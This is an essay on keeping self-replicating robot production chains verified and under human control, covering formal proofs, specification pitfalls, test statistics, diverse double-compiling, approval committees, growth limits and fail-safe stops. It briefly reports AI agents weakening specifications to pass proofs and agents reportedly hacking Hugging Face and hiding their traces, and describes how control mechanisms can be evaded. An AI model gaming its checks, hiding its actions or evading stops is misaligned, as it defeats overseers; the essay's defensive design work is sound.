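The developers of the seL4 kernel proved that its C code does what its specification requires, and on some processors they extended the proof to the binary code the processor runs. They also proved that the kernel prevents programs from changing or learning information without authorization. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) puts the effort of the verification at eleven person-years. Reusing the work takes much less effort. The share of Arm-based platforms with a verified seL4 rose from 13% to 90% in a year, and the proofs held on one new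 platform with no work from proof engineers, according to the seL4 conference abstracts (2025).

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which all this holds. The right-hand column below gives an invented example of how each of four assumptions might fail in a factory.

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as its model predicts, within its operating conditions | A processor next to a furnace overheats |
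| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on Arm) | A reviewer misses a mistake |
| The start-up code (about 1,200 lines) leaves the kernel in the right state | A controller restarts badly after a power cut |
| No device with direct access to memory misbehaves | A faulty network card overwrites the kernel |

The developers also assume that their logic is consistent and that the proof checker works, but they worry much less about these.

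The list gives an inspector a few specific things to examine instead of thousands of lines of code. It also shows when to check them again. If a chain switches to a cheaper network card, the kernel and its proof stay the same, but someone has to recheck the assumption about devices.

People disagree about how much proofs of separate components establish about the whole system. De Moura argues that if each component has a proof against a shared specification, the combination is correct by construction. In a keynote abstract published by seL4 (2026), Anjana Rajan warns that every component may behave as proven while the system remains unpredictable. Both can be right. Suppose engineers prove that each of two robot arms stays below a speed limit. Both arms will obey the limit when they work side by side, but they may still collide, because neither proof covers the other arm. To rule out collisions,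 the engineers need a specification for the pair.

### Software proofs written by AI

Eleven person-years is too much for most factory controllers, particularly if the design changes every few months. In 2026 AI cut this cost dramatically.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes the verification of parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's encryption library. The work required 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of code. Early in the project, one component of one algorithm took about six months. By September 2026, an agent could formalize, write and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, with a few days of human review. Better tools account for part of the speedup.

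In November, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that proved security properties of the compiled code behind the Signal messaging app. The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust.

*SafeJIT* (2026) comes closest to the problem of a machine that builds machines. It verifies a just-in-time engine, a program that translates other programs into processor instructions while they run. The proof shows that the engine emits safe code for every valid program it receives, so it covers both the builder and everything it builds. AI agents wrote nearly all of the proof in four weeks, guided by one researcher. The proof is about 75 times as long as the engine's C code, which would make it impractical for people to write. It establishes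 only safety, so the emitted code could still compute a wrong answer.

AI has also begun to check software that moves physical machines. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated workflow that proved more than 1,200 theorems about three existing programs with almost no human labour. The workflow found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

### Writing the right specification

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work is deciding what to prove. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the DeepMind team spent most of its effort on specifications. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) explains that a checker may certify a bad program if the specification is too weak, or reject a good one if the specification is too strong.

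De Moura cites an AI-written proof about zlib, a widely used compression library. The main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. This is useful to know, but it would also be true of two programs that left every file unchanged, so it doesn't prove that any compression happens.

A furnace specification can go wrong in the same way. If it requires only that the heating relay never closes above 850 °C, a controller that never closes the relay will pass. If engineers add that the relay must close within a second of every request, no controller can pass, because a request may arrive when the furnace is too hot. They need to limit the added requirement to requests made below, say, 800 °C.

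*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that a model can make its task easier by weakening the specification instead of improving the proof. Rewarding an AI for finished proofs gives it an incentive to do this, so the agent that writes the proof should not have permission to edit the specification. Engineers also cannot yet leave specification writing to AI. *LiveFMBench* (2026) found that AI systems still failed to produce correct specifications, even under best-effort conditions.

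Experts make mistakes too. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in libcrux, a verified encryption library. Two were in the mathematical specification, so code proved to match it would have the same bugs.

Several methods can reveal mistakes in a specification. Ho and colleagues keep each specification as close as possible to the official standard, line by line, so that a reviewer can compare the two. They also run the specification on official test cases and prove facts that should follow from it, for example that decryption reverses encryption. The DeepMind team reintroduced two old bugs into Signal's code, and its system proved that both altered versions were insecure.

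A factory could test its specification the same way, using deliberately bad controllers. Engineers might write one that ignores a sensor, one that never heats and one that responds an hour late, then check that the specification excludes all three. This will expose only the kinds of mistake that someone has imagined, so different people should write the specification and the bad controllers.

### From the program to the machine

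Faults can also lie just outside the part that a proof covers. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes had an AI agent attack the verified zlib code with more than 105 million automated test runs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one in the supporting software that every Lean program uses, and another fault in an unverified module for reading archives.

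With a robot, the proof leaves out much more. For example, the furnace controller described earlier closes its relay only when two sensors both read below 850 °C. If both read 40 degrees too low, the relay can close at 880 °C even though the program has done exactly what the engineers proved it would do.

The engineers can account for some of this error in the proof by assuming that at least one sensor is within 20 degrees of the true temperature. The relay closes only if both sensors read below 850 °C, so the true temperature must be below 870 °C when it closes. This conclusion fails only if both sensors are off by more than 20 degrees.

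The maintenance staff can also use it to work out what to check and how often. If a new sensor is accurate to 5 degrees and drifts by at most 2 degrees a month, it stays within 20 degrees for seven and a half months, so comparing it with an outside thermometer every six months would be enough. The two sensors may still drift together, since the same heat ages both. The relay needs a separate check because its contacts can weld shut and then fail to open when ordered to.

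A worn tool causes a similar problem. Suppose engineers have proved that a lathe's controller moves the cutter to the position in its instructions. If the cutting edge has worn back by 0.05 mm, every shaft's diameter will be 0.1 mm too large, because the error applies on both sides. The position log will show no error, so only measuring the shafts or the cutter will reveal the fault.

### How many tests are enough

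Proofs about the program therefore leave a large job for physical testing. If each trial has an independent probability p of failing, the probability of n successes in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A machine that fails one time in 100 has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, and a worse machine has an even smaller chance. Engineers who see 300 successes and no failures can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. To rule out a smaller failure rate p with the same confidence, they need about 3/p trials without a failure, because 3 is close to the natural logarithm of 20.

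| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Faulty machines per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 100 |

If a trial is one robot's four-hour test at Liuzhou, 30,000 trials would use three years of the plant's planned output. Testing alone can support a modest claim about a robot fairly quickly, but it takes too long for rare and dangerous failures, which is a good reason to prove whatever can be proved.

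A machine's failure rate has to be well below the 1% limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A machine with a failure rate of 0.5% gets through 300 trials only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% gets through 74% of the time. A plan that allows one failure passes more of the good machines, but it needs about 473 trials to support the same claim. The engineers have to choose the plan in advance, because if they restart the count after every failure, even a bad machine will eventually produce 300 successes in a row.

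The trials also have to be independent. If one screwdriver tightened all 2,000 screws in a robot on one morning, a wrong torque setting could have left every screw loose, so the robot is closer to one trial of the screw-tightening process than to 2,000.

Random trials are also poor at finding faults that need unusual conditions. The memory fault in Lean's supporting software appeared only when a file claimed a size within a few bytes of the largest number the computer could represent. Random sizes would almost never have triggered it. Test engineers look for such faults by choosing extreme cases. For a robot, these might include a full parts buffer, a cold start, or a power cut in the middle of a weld. These tests do not measure the failure rate in normal work, as random trials do, so both kinds are needed.

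### When the tools have changed

Thirty thousand successful trials are evidence about machines built with a particular set of tools. When those machines build the next generation, they become the tools. If they are worn, or differ from the machines that built them, the trials are weaker evidence about the new machines. A proof about a program still holds if the program is unchanged and the proof's assumptions about the hardware remain true.

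A physical test may give no warning that a growing error is about to make machines fail. Suppose a robot with the guide rails that gain 2 micrometres of error in each generation works correctly until the error passes 25 micrometres. The first twelve generations would pass every trial, even as the error grew to 24 micrometres. The thirteenth, with an error of 26 micrometres, would fail every trial. Measuring the rails would have shown the trend after two or three generations.

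The safest response is to repeat the tests for each generation, but over 20 generations this takes 6,000 trials for a failure-rate limit of 1 in 100 and 600,000 for a limit of 1 in 10,000. Engineers can run fewer trials if they also measure the tools. If a new lathe has the same dimensions, stiffness and cutting force, within known limits, as the one that made the tested parts, the earlier results are still good evidence. They are weaker evidence if a supplier has changed the steel, which measuring the lathe would not reveal. A reasonable plan is to run a few hundred trials on every generation, measure every tool, and reserve the largest test programmes for changes of design, material or supplier.

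### Comparing independent builds and outside standards

A faulty builder can pass a hidden fault to its products, even if their design is correct. Rereading the design will not reveal such a fault, but making the same item by a second, independent route and comparing the results may reveal it.

Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a method of this kind for compilers, the programs that turn source code into processor instructions. Many compilers build their own next version, much as a robot might build robots. To check a compiler A that was built from its own source code:

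1. Compile A's source code with an unrelated compiler, B. The result should behave like A, although its instructions differ because B translates differently.
2. Use this new program to compile A's source code again.
3. Compare the result with the original A, bit for bit.

If A and B are both sound, the two files should be identical. If A contains a hidden fault that is not in its source code, the files will differ unless B introduces the same fault, so B does not have to be perfect. The outline in the slides for Wheeler (2009), *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, includes a formal proof of the method and demonstrations on three compilers.

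The comparison works only if compiling the same source code twice gives the same file. Often it does not, because compilers may record the time or a folder name in the file. Engineers create a reproducible build by removing these differences. Anyone with the source code and the same tools can then rebuild a robot's program and confirm that the robot is running what its engineers approved. But if everyone uses the same faulty compiler, the copies will match even though they are all faulty. Wheeler's method addresses this by using a second compiler.

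Physical products never match exactly, so inspectors have to compare averages. Suppose an outside workshop builds a copy of one of the chain's gear-cutting machines from the same drawings, and the copy and the original each cut 50 gears. If the gears from each machine vary by about 5 micrometres, comparing one gear with another reveals little. But the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages is about 1 micrometre, so a difference of 3 or more deserves investigation. The workshop should use its own tools and measuring equipment, since anything borrowed from the chain could introduce the same fault into the copy.

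Comparing machines does not show which one is wrong when they differ, and a match does not help if the drawings are wrong. In a mailing-list exchange about Wheeler's method, Evron (2009) remarked that the question of trust can go up and down the chain forever, until people accept something on blind faith. Wheeler replied that the method can also check other components if the word "compiler" is widened to include them.

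For lengths, weights and temperatures, a factory can end its checks with a standard from outside the chain, such as a steel gauge calibrated by a measurement laboratory. The laboratory should recalibrate the gauge regularly, because gauges wear too. Staff also have to use it properly. A one-metre steel bar grows by about 12 micrometres for every degree of warming, so a gauge 4 degrees warmer than the rail beside it would introduce an error of nearly 50 micrometres, which is more than the guide rails accumulate in 20 generations.

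## Deciding which decisions people must keep

A measurement laboratory can establish whether a rail is a metre long, but its staff do not decide whether the factory should make more rails. Most people would want a person to make that decision. People usually call this "human control", a phrase that covers at least four arguments. Some are reasons to require a person, while others are reasons to require only a checker that the chain of machines did not build.

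### Legitimacy, accountability, wrong goals and an outside check

Legitimacy here means the right to decide for the people a decision affects. The 1980 NASA study retells a scenario by the physicist Freeman Dyson, in which a company develops a machine that builds copies of itself from desert rock and turns sunlight into electricity. The descendants of one machine could produce ten times as much power as the United States. After a bitter debate, Congress allows the machines to multiply across the western states, provided that each one records the original landscape and restores it if the site falls out of use.

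Residents can agree on every fact and still want different things, so a better computer model of the desert would not have settled that debate. For the decision to be legitimate, it has to be made by people who were chosen to make it. A plant manager may be an excellent judge of robots, but nobody chose her to decide what happens to a desert.

Accountability also calls for a person. *Guardrails for the future* (Jose, 2023) presents Microsoft's view that people should oversee machines effectively and be accountable to everyone else under the rule of law. If a robot crushes someone's hand, a court can punish a manager who ignored the warnings, but it cannot usefully punish a scheduling program. However, the manager must have had enough information and authority to prevent the accident. An engineer who signs for 500 decisions an hour without time to read them cannot prevent an accident, even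 if she takes the blame for it. Accountability does not require a person at every step, though, since a company can answer for the holes its automatic drills make.

The argument from wrong goals dates back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory with a program that maximizes productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. At a steady rate, the excess would be six months' output. If the factory also built its own machinery and doubled its output rate every two months, the excess would be about 20 months' output at the original rate.

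Wiener compares such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it from the factory where his son has just died in the machinery.

A program could halt the bottle factory when the warehouse is full, if someone thought to write that rule. But the owner might want a full warehouse, for instance before a strike. This is a reason to leave the goal, and the power to change it, with the people who want the product. They don't need to watch the machines, as long as relevant news reaches them in time.

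A check from outside the chain does not have to be a person. When Microsoft (2026) announced an AI transparency initiative in November, it said that existing controls cannot independently verify AI models' accounts of their own behaviour. A factory controller's reports on itself have the same weakness. A separately written program or an outside laboratory could catch the controller's errors, often more reliably than a person could. The Lucas–Penrose argument does not give people a logical advantage here, because it depends on a consistency that they cannot establish for themselves. But someone still has to choose the checker and act on its findings, and accountability matters for both tasks.

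### Whether people will stay in the chain anyway

These arguments would matter less if production always needed people. The 1980 NASA team expected people to remain for a long time but did not consider them indispensable. It described an industrialized nation as a self-replicating "organism" of people and machines, in which machines had taken over much of the heavy work and computers would gradually take over the planning.

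The next stage begins when automated design and manufacturing systems make the components of their own computers, machine tools and robots. Each generation of automated factories then costs less to build than the one before. The team called the result "superautomation", a term it credited to Albus (1976). At this stage, people might contribute little to replication except supervision and top-level guidance. In the final step, computers replace the top managers and robots take over any remaining physical work.

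The team considered the final step highly unlikely on Earth in the near term. People might want to keep some jobs for social or psychological reasons, and they might always decide which products to make. Some tasks would probably be harder to automate than expected, and automation would go only as far and as fast as it paid. The team thought full automation would almost certainly become possible on Earth in the long term, although it might not be economical. Its main advantage would be in places with no workforce.

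All of these reasons depend on what people want and what is profitable. They would not stop an owner who found that a computer could do the managers' work for less money.

In *Machine Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems and Manufacturing Singularity*, Putnik, Shah and colleagues (2021) make the stronger claim that intelligent manufacturing machines will always depend on people. They argue that such machines learn by inductive inference (generalizing from examples), which works well only when people take part. In support, they report four experiments, including measurements of how much people intervened while the machines learned. They also suggest that a superintelligence without people would have no purpose and so could hardly develop further.

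Putnik and colleagues call their work "a kind of position paper" because their method cannot prove that learning algorithms will always need human help. Experiments can show only that the algorithms of 2021 needed it. The language-model agents that diagnosed faults in a simulated factory do not refute the claim, because people built and trained them, but they show that the amount of help can shrink.

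People could also be indispensable without being in charge. Freitas and Merkle quote Evan Malone's question of whether a factory where an AI commands people is more or less self-replicating than one where people command robots. The audit of parts, tasks and instructions gives a mixed result, because an AI-commanded factory supplies its own decisions but not its own labour, while a human-commanded factory does the reverse. The difference in control is much clearer. Workers under an AI could in principle stop the factory by refusing to work, but those who hear only the next instruction through an earpiece may not know there is anything to refuse.

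A designer who wants people in charge therefore cannot rely on the chain needing them. The designer has to choose which decisions people keep and make the chain wait for those decisions.

### Sorting decisions by speed and consequence

People are too slow to keep every decision. Wiener warned that human criticism of a machine may remain possible in theory but come long after it could do any good. People may also fail to understand a machine they built themselves. Wiener pointed to draughts-playing programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He discussed them again in a later book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, when he asked whether a creator can play a significant game against its own creature.

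Wiener added that the power to intervene is useless without information. He compared an uninformed controller to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

The best reply is to give people the decisions that can wait. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observes that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it. Decisions that are rare, hard to reverse and dependent on what people want should stay with people. Machines can take those that are frequent, urgent and easy to reverse, if instruments can measure the result. On this basis, people should keep five kinds of decision:

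- Purpose: what the chain makes, and for whom. The NASA study considers seagoing machines that multiply and extract gold from seawater. They could work perfectly and still make so much gold that it lost most of its value. No test of the machines would reveal this mistake, and the study suggests fresh water as a better product.
- Growth: how many new machines stay to build more. Extra machines take up land, power and materials, and it is easier to postpone building them than to get rid of them.
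- Design changes: what later machines will be like. A bad change can spread to every machine that the chain builds afterwards.
- Sites: where the chain operates. Neighbours bear some of the costs without having chosen the factory. For the seagoing machines, the NASA study expected a need for international controls and an allocation of areas.
- Restart after a serious stop: whether it is safe to continue. The controller's own picture of the factory may have caused the problem, so its judgement that all is well is weak evidence. Waiting costs output but usually does no further harm.

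Machines can take over scheduling, deliveries, temperature control, tool changes and routine repairs. They should also be able to stop the work themselves, because an emergency may not leave time to ask anyone.

Design changes are the hardest to sort because there may be so many. In *Toward deep automation*, Eric Drexler argues that advanced manufacturing should be pictured as long lines of simple devices that each make one motion, as in mass production, not as humanoid robots building humanoid robots. If a simple device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the same money buys 1,000 times the output. Designing so many specialized devices is expensive, but Drexler expects AI to remove that obstacle by taking over the design work.

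If he is right, a factory could receive thousands of new designs a year. A person who had to approve each one would either delay production or start approving them without reading them. Instead, people can approve limits in advance on things like materials, forces and speeds, and let machines accept any design that stays within those limits and passes its tests. People should always decide on some changes themselves, including any change to the controller, the stop circuits or a machine's ability to build other machines.

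### A worked allocation for one robot factory

Suppose a plant makes 12,000 robots a year, each with 2,000 screws. A year's decisions might divide as follows, with invented figures throughout:

| Decision | Times a year | Who decides | Person-hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which robots to make, and for which customers | 1 | The owner's board | 40 |
| How many new robots stay to build more | 4 | An approval committee | 160 |
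| Changes to the controller, the stop circuits or the ability to build machines | 10 | The approval committee | 400 |
| Other design changes outside the approved limits | 90 | An engineer who did not propose them | 360 |
| Design changes within the limits | 2,900 | The controller, after tests | 0 |
| Restarts after a safety stop or an unexplained one | 10 | The duty engineer | 40 |
| Restarts after an ordinary jam | 190 | The controller | 0 |
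| How to tighten each screw | 24 million | The robots | 0 |

People spend 1,000 hours a year on these decisions, or five minutes per robot. Inspection, repairs and training take more time. A second site would also need the board's approval and the local authority's consent, but that decision might come up only once in ten years.

Suppose the design software proposes a lighter gripper finger in the same alloy. The finger stays within the approved limits and passes its tests, so the controller accepts it. Later, the software proposes a gripper that can also install motors, which only a separate station could do before. This gripper is cheap and works well, but it lets the robots carry out one more step in building other robots, so the proposal goes to the committee.

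This arrangement could fail if the controller decides which changes fall within the limits, because it could then approve its own work. A small program that the controller cannot alter should sort the proposals, and an engineer should check a random sample of the automatically accepted changes. If 5% of those 2,900 changes should have gone to a person, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

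### Keeping people able to decide

People may have formal authority over a decision but be unable to make it well. Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about process plants, points out that designers often automate whatever they can and leave operators an arbitrary collection of tasks. The operators mostly monitor the system and take over when something goes wrong.

Operators who rarely control a process by hand are badly prepared to take over, because skills fade with disuse. A formerly expert operator may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which someone responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do.

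Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. They also cannot check a faster computer's decisions in real time, and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's analysis to people who monitor AI agents doing office work.

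Bainbridge suggests using alarms to monitor the system, with further alarms to detect when the first ones fail. If shutting down is simple and cheap, she says the system should do it automatically. A process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the process. Operators can keep up their skills by running the process by hand for part of each shift or by practising on a simulator. The most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

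The invented plant avoids the half-hour limit because nobody has to watch a screen, but its engineers could still lose their skills. If five duty engineers share the ten serious restarts a year, each handles two, so a monthly simulated restart would give them far more practice.

Committee members may also become careless after approving 50 sound proposals in a row. The plant could test them with bad proposals, preferably in practice sessions rather than in the real queue. Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a computer if someone artificially increases its failures.

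Making people follow a script would be the wrong response to these weaknesses. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their usual solutions would work without that variation. Bainbridge likewise finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. An engineer who decides on restarts should have a checklist, but also the authority to refuse a restart even when every item on it looks normal.

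### Competition

A company that keeps people in these roles may lose business to one that does not. Drexler quotes a BBC report about a Chinese company whose chess-playing robot would have cost around $40,000 because of its expensive arm. The company says it cut the cost to $1,000 by having AI help with the engineers' work. In 1980, the NASA team saw foreign competitors putting similar pressure on American industry to automate faster.

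The amount of output lost while waiting for human approval depends on the decision. Suppose ten major design changes a year would each raise output by 1%, and the committee takes two days to review each one. The delays would lose a fifth of a day's output a year, which few companies would notice.

Delays to growth matter more because they compound. If approvals lengthen a plant's doubling time from 10 months to 10.5, a competitor that starts at the same size and needs no approvals will be about 22% larger after five years. The committee can avoid much of this delay by considering the next request while the plant is using its current allowance. If some delay remains, only a rule that binds all competitors can remove the advantage of skipping approval, which is one reason for legal duties of oversight.

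Keeping people involved may also have commercial value. Bainbridge expected people to remain in some systems because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them.

### Microsoft's draft code and the case for more autonomy

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own AI models. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. They must not pursue their own goals, extend their access, hide traces of their actions from human auditors, or continue autonomous work after their authorization expires. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model must fail a task if finishing it would break a rule.

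Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, said the issue had become urgent after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July and sometimes tried to hide what they had done, according to The Indian Express's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*.

A robot factory could adopt some of these rules almost unchanged. A controller authorized to build 500 new robots would stop at 500, even if customers were waiting, and would count a 501st as a failure. But Microsoft has not yet trained any models on the code and plans to use a revised version from 2027. The company also asked the public how the code should deal with systems of many agents, which matters a great deal for a production chain.

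Wiener doubted that anyone could have a machine that was both completely intelligent and completely obedient. He compared this wish to a slaveholder's, and supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. In its draft, Microsoft commits to useful and safe systems "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy, or capability", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%*. This compromise would matter little in most of a robot factory, since a program that schedules deliveries does not need general intelligence, but it would matter more for the design software.

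Drexler's proposal would give machines much more of the design work, and the benefits could be large. He expects cheaper production equipment to lower the cost of wind and solar power, pollution control and enclosed farming. He does not discuss who should approve the designs, so people could still limit them under his proposal.

Many companies already let AI agents act without a person approving every step. Microsoft accepts this in its transparency initiative, on the principle that greater autonomy requires greater transparency. Good records are a reasonable substitute for approval when someone can reverse a mistake the next day, but a poor one for decisions that are harder to reverse, such as building another factory.

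Microsoft and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, also disagree about AI consciousness. The Los Angeles Times article *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026) reports that Anthropic treats Claude's consciousness as an open question and encourages the model to explore it, while Microsoft's Suleyman insists that current AI systems are not conscious. A company could hold either view and still require a person's consent before a factory expands. But if a controller did have experiences, legitimacy would require people to consider its interests too, including when they decide to shut it down.

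### Dividing power among the people at the top

If every machine must obey one person, that person controls everything the machines can make. The owner of an ordinary factory who wanted to make weapons in secret would need the cooperation of many workers, and any of them could refuse or alert the authorities. An owner with a fully automated production chain would not need them. Drexler notes that AI could allow new weapons to be designed and deployed rapidly. He also expects abundance to make it cheap to give today's poor a high standard of living, but abundance would not limit what the owner could order the machines to do.

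An outside company could restrain the owner. Microsoft's code ranks its own rules above the policies of the business that operates a model, and those policies above the user's instructions. If a factory's controller ran on such a model, the owner could not override the code's absolute prohibitions, which include a ban on helping to make weapons. But many factories would then depend on rules that one company wrote and could change.

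Another option is to share authority within the chain by requiring several people to agree before it grows or makes a major design change. If the approval committee has five members and needs four votes, no single member can expand the factory, and any two can block an expansion. A deadlock does limited harm, since the factory can keep running at its present size.

The plant can also separate approval from operation. The operator proposes changes and runs the machines, while the committee can refuse a proposal but cannot give production orders. Someone who took over the committee could block growth but not order weapons, and someone who took over the operator's role could misuse the existing machines but not add to them or make a major change to their design. The machines would still have a single top-level controller, because they would accept an order to expand only if both bodies had signed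 it.

This protection disappears if the owner can appoint and dismiss the whole committee. Approval needs four of the five votes, so outsiders need only two seats to block a proposal. The local authority could fill one seat and an independent safety body the other, provided the owner cannot remove either member.

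## Setting approval points, growth limits and stops

A committee can block an expansion only if the machines cannot build without its consent. The designer therefore has to build a mechanism to enforce each decision reserved for people. An approval point, where work cannot continue until an authorized person consents, is one of four such mechanisms. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with the strongest relying least on the machines' cooperation.

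| Mechanism | What it depends on | How its failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| A report on what the chain is doing | Accurate figures, and a reader who can act on them | The reported number of machines does not match the power or parts used |
| A permission needed to continue (an approval point) | Controllers that refuse to work without it | Machines are running that no permission covers |
| A scarce input that people hold | No other source, no substitute and a small stock | Building goes on after the stock should have run out |
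| A cut in power or instructions | A cut that reaches every machine, with no battery or stored program that outlasts it | Machines are still working after the cut |

To catch a faulty report, someone has to compare it with a measurement the controller does not make. Suppose a plant reports 1,000 robots that draw 2 kilowatts each. The robots' electricity meter should show about 2 megawatts. If it shows 2.4 megawatts, 200 robots may be missing from the report, or the robots may be working harder than usual, so it is worth sending a person to count them.

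A permission should state a number and a date, such as "add 50 robots to the line by 31 March". If it only said "expand the line", the controller could choose how many to add. The permission expires on that date unless someone renews it, and the 50 should include robots still under construction.

Sitaker suggests requiring a physical act as permission. A person could carry each bucket of finished parts to the assembly robot, or do the last step that activates the new robot, such as fitting a fuse. This doesn't rely on software to check for consent, but it works only as long as the robots cannot get fuses and fit them themselves.

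Cutting the power is the strongest mechanism because no program can run a machine without energy. But it can also do damage, for example by stopping the ventilation or making a magnetic gripper drop its load. A plant can use the first three mechanisms every day and cut the power only when they fail.

### How fast a stop has to work

A chain goes on growing while people are trying to stop it. If the number of machines doubles every T days and a stop takes d days, the number multiplies by:

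2^(d/T)

The table applies this to a chain of 1,000 machines. Its last column gives the slowest stop that would keep the growth to 10%.

| Doubling time | Growth during a 30-day stop | 1,000 machines become | Slowest stop for 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1.06 times | 1,059 | 50 days |
| A month | 2 times | 2,000 | 4 days |
| A week | 19.5 times | about 19,500 | 23 hours |

A chain that doubled about every 82 days, the pace of UBTECH's recent expansion, would grow by about 29% during a 30-day stop.

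The designer can also start from the growth that people are willing to accept. If the number may grow by a factor of G at most before the stop takes effect, then:

d ≤ T × log₂(G)

To limit growth during a stop to 10%, the stop must take less than about a seventh of the doubling time (log₂(1.1) ≈ 0.1375). If the owner needs at least 30 days to stop the chain, the doubling time must be at least 218 days, and the approval committee should refuse any faster expansion.

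People may cause much of the delay in stopping growth. Suppose a problem appears in a weekly report up to 7 days late, the committee takes 14 days to meet, the order takes 2 days to reach every site, and the robots take another 7 days to finish work in progress. Over those 30 days, a chain that doubles monthly grows by 100%. If the duty engineer is allowed to stop growth without waiting for the committee, the delay falls to 16 days and the growth to 45%. Replacing the weekly report with daily counts would reduce them further, to 10 days and 26%.

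The formula assumes that the stop reaches every machine. If it misses one in 1,000, and that machine and its descendants can still build, ten doublings restore the original number. This takes ten years if the chain doubles yearly but ten weeks if it doubles weekly. After any stop, someone therefore has to check that every machine has stopped.

### Stops that need a signal and stops that act when it ends

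Freitas and Merkle include an external veto among their design choices for replicators, which lets someone outside disable or shut down the machine. Their example is BattleBots, a televised contest between armed robots, whose rules require the remote control to be able to override anything a robot does autonomously. The rules also require a fail-safe that shuts off all power for movement and weapons within one second if the transmitter is switched off or stops transmitting.

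The override can stop a robot only if the robot receives a signal, whereas the fail-safe stops it when a signal ends. If the receiver breaks, a robot that relies on an override keeps working normally until someone presses the button and nothing happens. Only regular drills can find the fault in time. With the fail-safe, the robot stops as soon as the receiver breaks, which alerts operators to the fault.

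Some machines cannot stop instantly. The BattleBots rules allow a robot's combustion engine to start slowing to idle within one second, provided that a clutch or similar device keeps the idling engine from moving the robot or its weapon dangerously. A factory could similarly keep a furnace hot while cutting power to the robots that load it.

An intruder could record a signal that means "carry on" and replay it after the real transmitter has gone silent. Each message therefore needs a digital signature and a number that changes every time, so that the machines can reject old ones.

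Freitas and Merkle also describe an embedded veto, an automatic switch inside the replicator that blocks replication in well-defined circumstances. Their example is tobacco that researchers genetically modified to carry one gene that stops seeds from germinating and another that suppresses the first. The seeds grow normally when the plants pollinate themselves, but if the plants cross with ordinary tobacco, the two genes separate and the seeds cannot grow. A robot factory could imitate this by giving every robot a block that prevents it from building others, and keeping the device that removes the block at the factory. A thief could then use a stolen robot but could not make it build more.

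An embedded veto works without contact and without anyone noticing a problem, but only in circumstances the designer foresaw. Freitas and Merkle note that earlier "terminator" crops had only limited success. An external veto can deal with surprises if someone notices them in time. A chain should have both because they fail for different reasons.

### False stops and who may restart

A fail-safe that reacts to every lost message will stop the plant constantly. Suppose the transmitter sends one message a second and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting lost. A robot that stops at the first loss will stop about 86 times a day. If it waits for three losses in a row, it will stop about once in 32 years, but it will react two seconds later. In a plant with 1,000 such robots, one will still stop about every 12 days. Messages often get lost in bursts, for instance when a crane blocks an antenna,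 so engineers should measure the real loss rate before they choose how many losses trigger a stop.

At one robot every ten minutes, production loses six robots for each hour it is stopped, plus any work that the stop spoils. False stops also affect safety, because if 99 stops in 100 are false, staff may start pressing the restart button without looking or find a way to bypass the device.

Stopping growth is much less disruptive than stopping production. If the permission to add robots to the line lapses, the existing robots can keep filling orders. For a chain that doubles in size every year, each day of delay leaves it about 0.2% smaller than it would otherwise have been. The designer can therefore have growth stop over a minor doubt, but require stronger evidence to shut down the whole plant.

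The BattleBots rules contain a useful principle for restarts. When someone switches a robot on, all its autonomous functions stay off until a specific remote command enables them, and a light on the outside shows when they are on. In a factory, the return of power or of the signal should likewise leave the machines waiting. A restart could go in stages:

1. The power comes back on, but the machines cannot move.
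2. The duty engineer finds the cause of the stop, counts the machines and compares their instructions with the master copy.
3. The engineer allows ordinary production.
4. The approval committee renews the permission to grow, if the stop cancelled it.

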